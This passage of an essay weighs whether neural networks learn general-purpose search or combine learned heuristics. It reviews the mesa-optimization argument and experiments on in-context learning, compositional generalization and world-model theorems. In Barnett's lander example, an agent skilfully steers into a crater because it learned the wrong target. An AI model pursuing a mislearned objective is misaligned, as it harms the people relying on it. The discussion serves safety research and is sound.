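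With that remedy, we can still compare environments, since more diversity at a given level still means more reason to search. But we can't tell whether any actual environment is diverse enough to favor search. For the delivery company, N is a million if we count jobs and 10 if we count the options for each feature, and the two counts give opposite answers. To choose between them, we have to know whether rules for the options combine, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

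A second footnote defends the model's assumption that f(x), the effort needed to find a searcher, doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called the original, stronger version of the footnote "blatantly false", arguing that an efficient searcher has to contain knowledge about its environment, since otherwise it would repeat work that training had already done. How hard a search is depends heavily on the structure of the problem. Finding the longest path through a network of points, for example, is hard in general but easy if the connections all run one way and never form a loop. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the effort would vary somewhat, and they weakened the footnote to say only that it is relatively independent of the environment. They still suspected that environments differ mainly in how much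 optimization they need, while the commenter had the opposite intuition.

The disagreement affects the result. Suppose the optimization needed to build search rises in proportion to N, and let f(x) be Nx²/20, which matches the earlier x² at N = 20. The best x is then 10 for any N up to 2,000. With 200 instances, search supplies 10 of the 55 bits for each instance, whereas under the earlier formula it supplied all 100. Its share still rises with N because tuning is divided among more instances, but greater diversity no longer leads training to build a more powerful searcher.

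f(x) would rise in this way if each instance had its own rules. The same commenter pointed out that search works only if the network can identify its options, predict their results and evaluate those results. A network facing a thousand environments with different rules would have to learn a thousand world models, or learn how to acquire one on the spot. If the instances share their rules, one world model is enough and f(x) can stay nearly constant, but heuristics can then exploit the shared rules too. This arithmetic therefore fits best where the rules stay the same but the right action still varies unpredictably from case to case. Mazes with random walls and the letter game meet both conditions, but it is less clear that driving, conversation or laboratory work do.

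### How many training tasks it takes

No published experiment estimates P or f(x) for a real network. The closest experiments vary the number of training tasks and test whether the network can handle tasks outside the training set. They study in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights learns a task from examples in its input.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and predicted each output from its inputs and the examples before it. The training tasks came from a fixed pool of up to about a million. Every sequence of examples was new,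 so a network could memorize the tasks but not the sequences.

Two known methods served as benchmarks. The memorizing method stores every task in the pool and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that better fit the examples so far. No method does better on tasks from the pool. Ridge regression, a standard formula, calculates the hidden numbers directly from the examples and is the best method for tasks from the full range of possibilities.

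With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the network behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression. To find out where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues kept the pool fixed and gave the network more training sequences. The extra training made the network less like ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it from 32,768 tasks upwards, even though the memorizing method would have scored better on the training tasks. For a smaller network, the change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Enlarging that network raised its threshold, and penalizing large weights lowered the main network's threshold.

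Here, variety in training clearly led the network to a general method. The network did better on new tasks than the memorizing method did, even after Raventós and colleagues had smoothed that method as favorably as possible, so it wasn't just blending tasks it had stored. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Similarly, adding dimensions to the delivery company's rules increases the number of possible cases much faster than the number of things to learn.

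The budget model fits the results above the threshold less well. More training means a larger P, and once a more powerful searcher is no longer worthwhile, any further budget in the model goes into tuning for individual instances. The network should therefore have drifted towards memorizing. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did see such a drift in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. In the urn task, even networks trained with a large number of urns moved slowly towards memorizing, a result they contrast with the earlier claim.

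They explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but it takes a longer description, which grows with every task. Early in training, the network uses the general method because it is simpler, but evidence for memorizing gradually outweighs that advantage. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable constants, closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training. Wider networks memorized more. The time before a network switched to memorizing grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so with enough tasks the switch might never happen in practice.

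Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of training tasks, which may explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. Each task was a Markov chain, a process that moves between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next state. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorized them. With more chains it first learned a general method, but with fewer than about 7,000 it eventually switched to memorizing. Above 7,000 it apparently would have kept the general method indefinitely, though this figure is extrapolated from how long networks took to switch.

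Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between learning the general method and memorizing the chains. The part of the network that computes the general method takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. When they slowed the formation of the general part, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Near the threshold, networks trained on identical tasks from different starting weights split into two groups, one of which never learned the general method. Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve chains, which the budget model does not include.

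The constant formation time is the closest experimental counterpart to the assumption that f(x) doesn't depend on N. But Gibson and colleagues traced the general method that formed in that time to a circuit that doesn't search. The circuit, called a statistical induction head, estimates the next state by averaging what followed earlier occurrences of the current one, without proposing or scoring alternatives. The researchers also found that a simplified network without this circuit could make the same general predictions, again without search, by compressing the whole sequence into one summary and decoding it.

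Raventós and colleagues did not study how their networks computed their answers, but the formula the networks matched doesn't require search either. Ridge regression solves a set of linear equations, much as Gauss-Jordan elimination does. The memorizing method, the other formula used for comparison, looks more like selection because it scores a list of stored candidates against the examples. So in these experiments, more diversity moved networks away from the method that resembles search, at least as the formulas are written. The budget model allows only two options, heuristics for single instances and search. It omits a fixed procedure that works for every instance, which is what training produced on these tasks.

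A recent result suggests that even the word "procedure" may be too strong. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) tests kernel machines on the regression problem. A kernel machine compares a new input with every stored training example and returns a weighted sum of their answers. Its measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so training cannot build new internal circuits. In one setting with only 16 training tasks, the machines came close to the general solution as the data grew, then began to memorize as it grew further. Measurements with up to 50,000 training sequences agreed with Turnbull and Simon's theory, which they extended to a trillion sequences.

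Their explanation is that such machines learn the simple parts of a function first. The general solution is roughly the memorizing one with only its simpler terms kept, those that multiply at most three input numbers together. In their account, the machines succeed on new tasks because they underfit. This is strong evidence against inferring search from success on unseen instances, because interpolation between stored examples was enough. It is weaker evidence about harder problems, because regression happens to have a general solution that is simple in this mathematical sense, and nothing suggests that Sokoban does.

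### Count and variety

These experiments also show that the number of tasks is only part of what matters, which bears on the vagueness of N. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers on directions within a chosen angle of a central one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on directions in or near the region they had seen. They did well in every direction, including the one opposite the center, when the angle was about 120 degrees or more.

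The threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where a quarter of all directions lie outside that range, which suggests that the networks took more than a small step beyond the training data. The ten-dimensional result alone could look like a small step, because 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of directions there. The threshold was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. A two-layer network has little room for a search with many steps, so the general method here probably isn't that kind of search.

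Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks together, across 480 networks. With few tasks, networks only memorized. With many tasks from a narrow region, they handled new tasks from that region but failed outside it. They generalized everywhere only when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. Turnbull and Simon reach a related conclusion from their theory, that what matters is how closely the training tasks follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They substantially delayed memorization in transformers by making the tasks fit that shape better without changing their number. N alone therefore cannot represent the effect of the tasks' spread or the shape of their distribution.

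Still, the number of tasks matters in less artificial settings. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict one column of a data table from others. Each choice of a column to predict and columns to use is a separate task, so a table with ten columns yields 5,120 of them. With the data held fixed, raising the number of tasks from five to tens of thousands improved performance on other tables from barely above guessing to good. The number of tasks mattered more than the amount of data. Like the delivery jobs, though, these tasks are combinations of a few parts, in this case columns, and we can't tell from the result what method the networks learned. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that a larger pool of tasks narrows the gap between familiar and new tasks, both for systems that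 learn their own internal features and for systems that cannot. In systems that cannot, accuracy improved on new tasks but fell on familiar ones.

Nearly all the unseen tasks in these experiments are new instances, with different hidden numbers but the same kind of relationship between inputs and outputs. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which the relationship itself changed between training and testing. Transformers largely failed at those, even after training on varied tasks. That kind of novelty is closer to new rules, where step 2 is most plausible. Training on diverse tasks had not produced a general method there, with or without search.

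## Whether learned pieces cover unseen combinations

The regression and Markov chain experiments mostly tested new instances, but step 2 depends more on new combinations. The main reply to step 2 is that a network can learn a very large number of heuristics from a lot of data and combine them to suit any situation. If the heuristics combine well enough, the network never needs to search.

### The switch-case agent

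In 2020, Matthew Barnett (a different person from Gillen's co-author) described an agent of this kind, which he called a switch-case agent. It identifies the current state of the world, runs the routine stored for that state, and then repeats. It doesn't compare actions or score them against an objective. Barnett's example is a lunar lander trained on landscapes where every landing pad is red. If red ground is to the left, the lander fires its right thruster a little harder than its left. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it eases off both.

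Barnett argued that an agent with the same loop could become very capable, because its routines could be arbitrarily complicated. One routine might prove theorems and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. His main concern was safety, since an agent could competently pursue the wrong thing without being a mesa-optimizer. For example, on a landscape with a blue pad and a red crater, the lander would steer skillfully into the crater.

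Hubinger replied that the more capable version sounded like ordinary optimization with a switch that sets the objective, which fits the mesa-optimization framework. He also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous would need optimization. Barnett objected that one can describe anything as maximizing an objective if the objective may be a list of special cases. For example, if someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, an objective that covers both branches explains nothing beyond what the instructions already explain.

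Another commenter pointed out that computing the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. Barnett agreed, but said that the search was only a routine the agent called and that the fault lay in the loop around it. The commenter, who had first thought Barnett meant agents with no search anywhere, accepted this. The answer is good enough for Barnett's point about safety, but it doesn't help against step 2, because an agent that handles unfamiliar cities by running a route-finder gives us no reason to think that heuristics alone would handle them.

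A bare switch also has trouble with combinations. If the lander has one routine for dust storms and another for a failing thruster, it can't respond to both at once, because the loop runs only one routine at a time. Adding a case for every pair brings back the problem of too many combinations. Answering step 2 therefore requires a library of pieces that can act together.

### Solving problems in advance

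Neural networks can blend what they have learned smoothly, instead of only switching between pieces of it. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge used a distinction from statistics to describe how this works.

Let L(x, y) measure how bad the answer y is for the problem x. Direct optimization searches for the y that minimizes L(x, y) for each new x, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves from the current position. Amortized optimization uses a large collection of problems with good solutions to adjust the parameters φ of a function f in advance, until f(x; φ) is close to the good solution on average. The parameters then stay fixed, and the answer to any new problem x is f(x; φ).

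The same objective can lead to direct or amortized optimization. One commenter gave the example of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can use it directly, by having the language model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or amortize the work by training the language model on the scores until its first answer tends to be good.

The name comes from spreading the initial computation over many uses. Suppose collecting the solutions and training the network together take as much compute as solving a million problems directly. If a forward pass takes almost no compute by comparison, the network saves compute overall after about a million problems.

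The drawback is that the range of problems the network can solve depends on how well f generalizes and on what the data contained. A chess program with a tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, whereas an amortized player has to learn from millions of games. Given unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would find the best estimate of what solutions in its data look like. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A better model would better imitate how people today imagine such a book.

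Millidge therefore holds only a weaker form of the reply to step 2. He thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to cases arbitrarily far from their training data, and he suspects the same is true of learned functions in general. He expects the most advanced systems to be mostly amortized but to include some search, as game programs with a hand-written tree search do, though he is very unsure. He says people similarly rely on habit in familiar tasks and plan deliberately when a task is new and they have the energy. If so, search helps most on the problems that the argument is about, but this doesn't show that only search could solve them.

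Amortized training also doesn't determine how the network computes f. If computing a solution is the best way to match the solutions in the data, training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge thought this would be difficult in a forward pass of fixed length, but a commenter doubted that anyone knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses a library of heuristics.

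### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four language models use to do arithmetic. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which components affected the answer. The components they found account for 96 percent of the model's performance on these problems.

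Most of the calculation happens in the second half of the network, where each arithmetic operation needs only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent of the total. A neuron here is a unit that becomes active when its input matches some pattern. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or is in a certain range.

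No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, one rule might favor results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 165, and a third results ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three, and it is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from the rules and outputs the number with the highest total. There are about half a million additions whose result is at most 1,000, far more than the 3,200 neurons that handle them.

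To check that the model relies on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because the model uses several types of rule on each problem. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. This had the same effect at every stage of training they examined, so the rules had apparently not replaced an earlier method.

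The method sometimes fails. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

These results are good evidence that a network can use heuristics even where an exact procedure exists, and that combining heuristics can be as simple as adding their scores. They are weaker evidence about whether heuristics work on new problems, because the models were trained on enormous amounts of text and nobody checked which of these problems appeared in it.

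### Withholding combinations on purpose

Researchers who control the training data can settle that question. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a table of weights. For each task, they added a few modules together in chosen proportions to make a small network that turned input numbers into output numbers. They then trained a separate, ordinary network to reproduce those outputs from the inputs and a description of the task, and left some combinations of modules out of its training.

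When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the trained network's answers on combinations withheld from training accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the variation in the correct answers. This held for six ways of describing the task, including one that only showed examples of it. The number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better on withheld combinations, even though they had more room to memorize the training tasks.

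Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing the tasks would take a number that grows exponentially. For one kind of task, this result supports the earlier count of 60 rules for a million delivery jobs. The proof shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't establish when gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

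Success also depended on which combinations the training included. If a module never appeared, the network couldn't learn it, and performance dropped noticeably if some modules appeared only rarely. The training combinations also had to connect all the modules, directly or through other modules. If the modules split into two halves that never appear together, several different sets of modules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on tasks that mix the halves. No method, with or without search, could reliably get those tasks right, because the training data don't determine the right answers.

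The researchers found the same pattern in a grid world where each task combined several rewards and the network had to produce the best policy. This is close to retargeting, since the network takes a new mix of goals and produces good actions for it. But they didn't test for search inside that network, so the result shows only that ordinary training can produce this ability.

Their definition of a task family favors the reply to step 2 in one respect, because it requires that a reasonably short program can combine the parts. This allows a few exceptions, like the vase in Ruthenis's platform game, but excludes families where most or all combinations are special cases. The experiment therefore shows that learned pieces can cover unseen combinations when the world combines its parts in a regular way, but how regular the real world is remains an open question.

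A robot experiment suggests how much variety in training is needed to cover unseen combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. It trained on a third of the possible commands.

| Words | Possible commands | Commands in training | Success on unseen commands |
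|---|---|---|---|
| 6 verbs, 6 adjectives, 5 nouns | 180 | 60 | 85.1% |
| 4 verbs, 4 adjectives, 3 nouns | 48 | 16 | 29% |

In both versions, the robot did equally well on the commands it had practiced. Each verb appeared in an average of about ten training commands with the larger vocabulary, compared with four with the smaller one, so it was easier to separate the verb's contribution from the rest of the command. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found something similar for images, where the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but still made mistakes.

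### Language skills in new mixtures

Researchers cannot withhold combinations this neatly from a model trained on much of the internet. Arora and Goyal (2023) approached the problem mathematically in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assumed that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a very long list, and that a model's errors on simple comprehension questions track its errors in predicting text. They also relied on the observation that making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the prediction error.

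Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts, and a tenfold increase in scale reduces this to 5 percent. If we join the texts in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10 percent of the pairs. Each pair uses twice as many skills as a single text, and we can group these skills into random pairs. The larger model therefore does at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller model does on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this result to groups of four skills. A list of 10,000 skills has more than 400 trillion groups of four, so most of them never occur in the training data, and the model must handle many groups it has never seen.

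Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills. They deliberately avoid defining what that means, and they don't cover texts of a different kind from those in training. If their assumptions hold, though, a network that gets better at predicting text becomes competent at unseen combinations of skills, whatever the mechanism.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. A model had to use several randomly chosen skills in a short text on a random topic, with fewer sentences than skills. In a stricter version, they removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

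They also estimated an upper limit on the share of combinations of skills and topic that the training data could have contained. On average, a given skill appears in at most about 1.4 percent of short texts and a given topic in about 0.2 percent, and the data contain at most 50 billion sentences. They multiplied these figures together to get the limit.

| Skills per text | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, stricter version | Combinations possibly in training |
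|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | no useful limit |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | no useful limit |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | no useful limit |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | at most 7% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | at most 0.1% |

In the stricter version, GPT-4 succeeded on 12 of every 100 combinations of five skills. At most 7 of those 12 could have been in the data, so at least 5 were new. With six skills, nearly all of its successes were new. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, succeeded on 40 percent of combinations of two skills, 4 percent of three and none of four, which agrees with the theory that larger models can handle larger combinations.

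The scores are now out of date, and they were somewhat generous because GPT-4 graded the texts and only the best of three attempts counted. The estimate of novelty assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs, and it uses a public dataset in place of GPT-4's undisclosed training data. Even so, the margin for six skills is wide enough to allow for a fairly large error, so it is hard to maintain that language models of 2023 could only repeat combinations they had read.

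### When the pieces form a chain

Someone who writes a metaphor about sewing can mostly add the other skills alongside it. But in many problems, the result of one step is the input to the next. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested three such problems: multiplying multi-digit numbers, working out from clues which attributes belong to which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are next to each other.

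GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy on all three problems fell towards zero as the problems got larger. To rule out lack of practice as the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on solutions with every step written out.

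The models appear to have been matching fragments of familiar calculations. When a model solved a new problem correctly, the partial calculations it needed had occurred in training significantly more often than when it failed. In one set of correctly answered multiplications, 82.3 percent of the written solutions contained at least one mistake in the intermediate steps. This evidence is correlational, but it is roughly what one would expect if the models were relying on remembered pieces.

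Dziri and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that long chains of steps tend to fail. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, 100 steps succeed 37 percent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 percent. In a second version of the argument, a later step can correct a mistake by accident, with probability at most c. The chance of success on very long chains then cannot exceed c/(c + ε), which is tiny if accidental corrections are much rarer than mistakes. A system that checked its work could have a much higher limit, such as 90 percent if it were nine times as likely to correct a mistake as to make one.

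These results are weaker evidence for step 2 than they first seem. Long multiplication doesn't require search, and neither does the list problem, which has a fast standard method. The models lacked a reliable general procedure. The argument about errors also applies to any system with unreliable steps, so a network carrying out a long internal search would be just as fragile.

Longer chains are also a different test from new mixtures. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and classified each solution by how its operations nest. The models succeeded with more numbers than they had seen in training and with new arrangements of operations, which suggests they reused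 parts of earlier solutions.

Other recent experiments appear to conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, models that practiced two-part problems became much better at three-part ones. Accuracy was 69 percent instead of 40 for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78 percent instead of 58 for one with 30 billion.

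The difference may be that *OMEGA* excluded examples that needed both skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this directly with chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If a model had seen some two-part chains before reinforcement learning, it improved substantially on chains of three to five parts. If it had seen none, it didn't improve at all, even though it could do every part separately. This suggests that passing a result from one step to the next is a separate skill, which a model has to learn before it can extend that skill to longer chains. However, the same paper notes that Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so the question is still open.

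How a model is trained probably also matters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared the written solutions of two versions of a model. The version trained by reinforcement learning used a wider variety of short skill sequences, while the version trained to imitate solutions relied more on long, fixed sequences. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

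Learning the pieces is therefore not enough, as defenders of step 2 would expect. But after modest practice at combining pieces, a network often gains the missing ability and can then handle combinations it did not practice. This is hard to explain if learned pieces *cannot* cover unseen combinations.

### What does the combining

A defender of search can accept all of this and ask what selects the pieces and puts them in order. A network that has to use five of its 20 skills in the right order has 1,860,480 possible sequences. If it regularly finds a good sequence for new problems, something inside it is narrowing the options to suit each problem, which is what Wentworth means by general-purpose search. The experiments suggest that choosing and ordering the skills is the difficult part. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that success depends crucially on recognizing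 that a task is a combination and matching each skill to its step.

The opposite answer is that combining learned pieces often requires no choice. In Nikankin and colleagues' models, every rule that applies adds to the scores, with no step that selects among them. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, the task description specifies the modules. In the chains of algebra problems, the question gives the order, so the model only has to carry each answer into the next problem.

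When the order of skills isn't given, a network could still use a learned rule to pick each next skill based on the problem and the work so far. It would then never have to evaluate all the possible sequences at once. Barnett's loop works like this if its routines are small and it runs many times. In Sourbut's terms, each choice is a reaction, because the rule produces only one candidate.

The defender can respond that the rule that picks the next piece has the same problem, because it is another heuristic and will also be applied to combinations that never occurred in training. Whether this matters depends, as with the delivery jobs, on how many features the rule has to use together.

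The two sides are partly describing the same mechanism. Wentworth argued that search can be efficient because it breaks a big problem into small choices, and the skeptic argues that heuristics are enough because a network can make small choices one after another. Work on amortization makes the boundary between search and heuristics even less clear. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses learned optimizers, networks that learn from many tasks how to improve a solution step by step. The procedure is amortized because training produces it in advance, but it refines an answer to the problem at hand, as direct optimization does.

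Researchers could still test whether a network searches or picks one piece at a time and commits to it by giving it problems whose obvious first step is wrong. In the maze, a network that commits would walk to the dead end at P and have no other route ready. A network that searches would have kept alternatives or could generate them. Such problems should therefore separate the two better than problems that are merely new.

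In Countdown, Park and colleagues found that models had lasting trouble with "right-heavy" solutions, where most of the work is on the right-hand side, even when they compared solutions with the same number of nested operations. To make 6 from 20, 2, 3 and 4, one can write 20 − (2 × (3 + 4)), but a model writing from left to right has to commit to "20 −" before it has worked out the rest. In ((3 + 4) × 2) − 8, each later step builds on a result the model already has. One would expect this trouble from a model that chooses its next piece without looking far ahead, although the result doesn't rule out other causes.

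## What has been proved about general problem-solvers

Experiments like those on Countdown and *Skill-Mix* test particular networks, whereas a theorem could show what every sufficiently capable system must do, regardless of its design and training. Step 3 is the natural candidate for such a proof because it is the claim that success on new problems *must* come from computation fitted to each problem when it arrives. Nobody seems to have proved it in that form, but several theorems are similar enough to help evaluate it.

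### A capable agent encodes its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an internal model of the world, at least implicitly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent could do without one, because the world is its own best model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always observe which state it is in. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a set of alternative sequences, where completing any one counts as success.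 The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

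√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the largest possible error is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even for a poor agent, with a failure rate of 90 percent, the error is at most 0.06 if that rate holds up to depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes and then closes again. To meet its goal, the robot must press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds with red if the door opens at most r times, and with blue if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome. If r is 6, red succeeds 35 percent of the time and blue 65 percent. If r is 7, red succeeds 62 percent of the time and blue 38 percent. A perfect agent therefore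 switches from blue to red at 7, and an observer can conclude from the switch that the door opens on close to 70 percent of pushes. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two chances are fairly close, and longer series of pushes narrow that range.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only ever have to achieve goals by the next step. No procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, because the agent can choose the action most likely to succeed without estimating how likely it is to succeed.

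Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

This result improves on the best-known earlier one, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem only shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller's policy is deterministic. A controller that did the same thing in every state would therefore count as a "model" of the system.

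*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot observe the whole state. For agents that randomize, the failure rate has to be below one half, because the robot could otherwise flip a coin between the buttons, which always gives at least half the best achievable chance and reveals nothing about the door. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem needs only goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original version assumed.

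Two other recent papers study what an agent must hold in memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent's average performance on certain prediction tasks is close to the best possible, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. If its memory were identical after two such histories, it would have to make the same prediction after both, and one would be wrong. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that agents in the earlier theorems are told which task or environment they are in. It studies agents that have to work this out from experience, so any knowledge of the world has to be in their memory.

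### A world model without search

A planner needs a world model, so these theorems show that one requirement for search is met. But an agent can have a world model and never search. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning.

The robot at the door could manage with one stored number and one formula. It multiplies 0.7 by one more than the number of pushes, rounds down, and presses red if r is at least that large. For ten pushes this gives 7, the correct switching point. The robot has a model of the door, but it never generates or compares plans.

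The agent doesn't need to plan a route to its goal either. In Cifuentes's proof for agents that cannot observe the state, the goals have no deadline, so the best policy after the first choice is to move at random until the required state and action come up. The only reasoning the agent needs is the arithmetic behind that first choice. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer. An agent could pass every test this proof uses by storing a probability for each transition, applying a formula and then moving at random. It would do badly at many practical tasks, where speed matters, but the conclusion about world models follows from those tests alone.

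A more basic obstacle to getting step 3 from such a theorem is that its premise and conclusion are both about the policy, not the computation that produces it. Two systems with the same policy encode the same world model, even if one plans and the other looks up every answer in an enormous table. The 2026 result about memory does concern the agent's internals, but it covers only what information the agent keeps, not how the agent turns that information into an action.

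Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well on many goals, whether or not it practiced them in training. They also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, so the theorem covers new goals but not new rules. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt does cover changes to the environment, and concludes that an agent able to adapt to enough of them must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed world. They also conclude that an agent that cannot feasibly learn the environment's rules in advance has no guarantee of success on long tasks and will have to learn as it goes; the same is true of an agent that uses general-purpose search.

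### Short rules, long tables

The enormous table is possible only in principle, so a defender of step 3 can argue from size. If the best policy takes far more space to store than the rules of the world, a system of realistic size would do better to store the rules and compute its actions as needed. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed worlds where this difference in storage size can be made arbitrarily large.

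A small case of the construction is a game played on a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each turn, the player earns a point if the first digit after the binary point is 1. Then that digit disappears and the others move one place to the left. For a small penalty, the player can press a button that adds 1 in the fourth place after the move. If the digit arriving there is 0, it becomes 1 and earns a point four turns later. If it is already 1, it becomes 0 and carries a 1 into the third place, as in ordinary addition, and the penalty is just large enough to make this not worthwhile. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever the fifth digit before the move is 0.

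A table of best actions has to divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips:

| Number | First five digits | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/32 | 00000 | Press |
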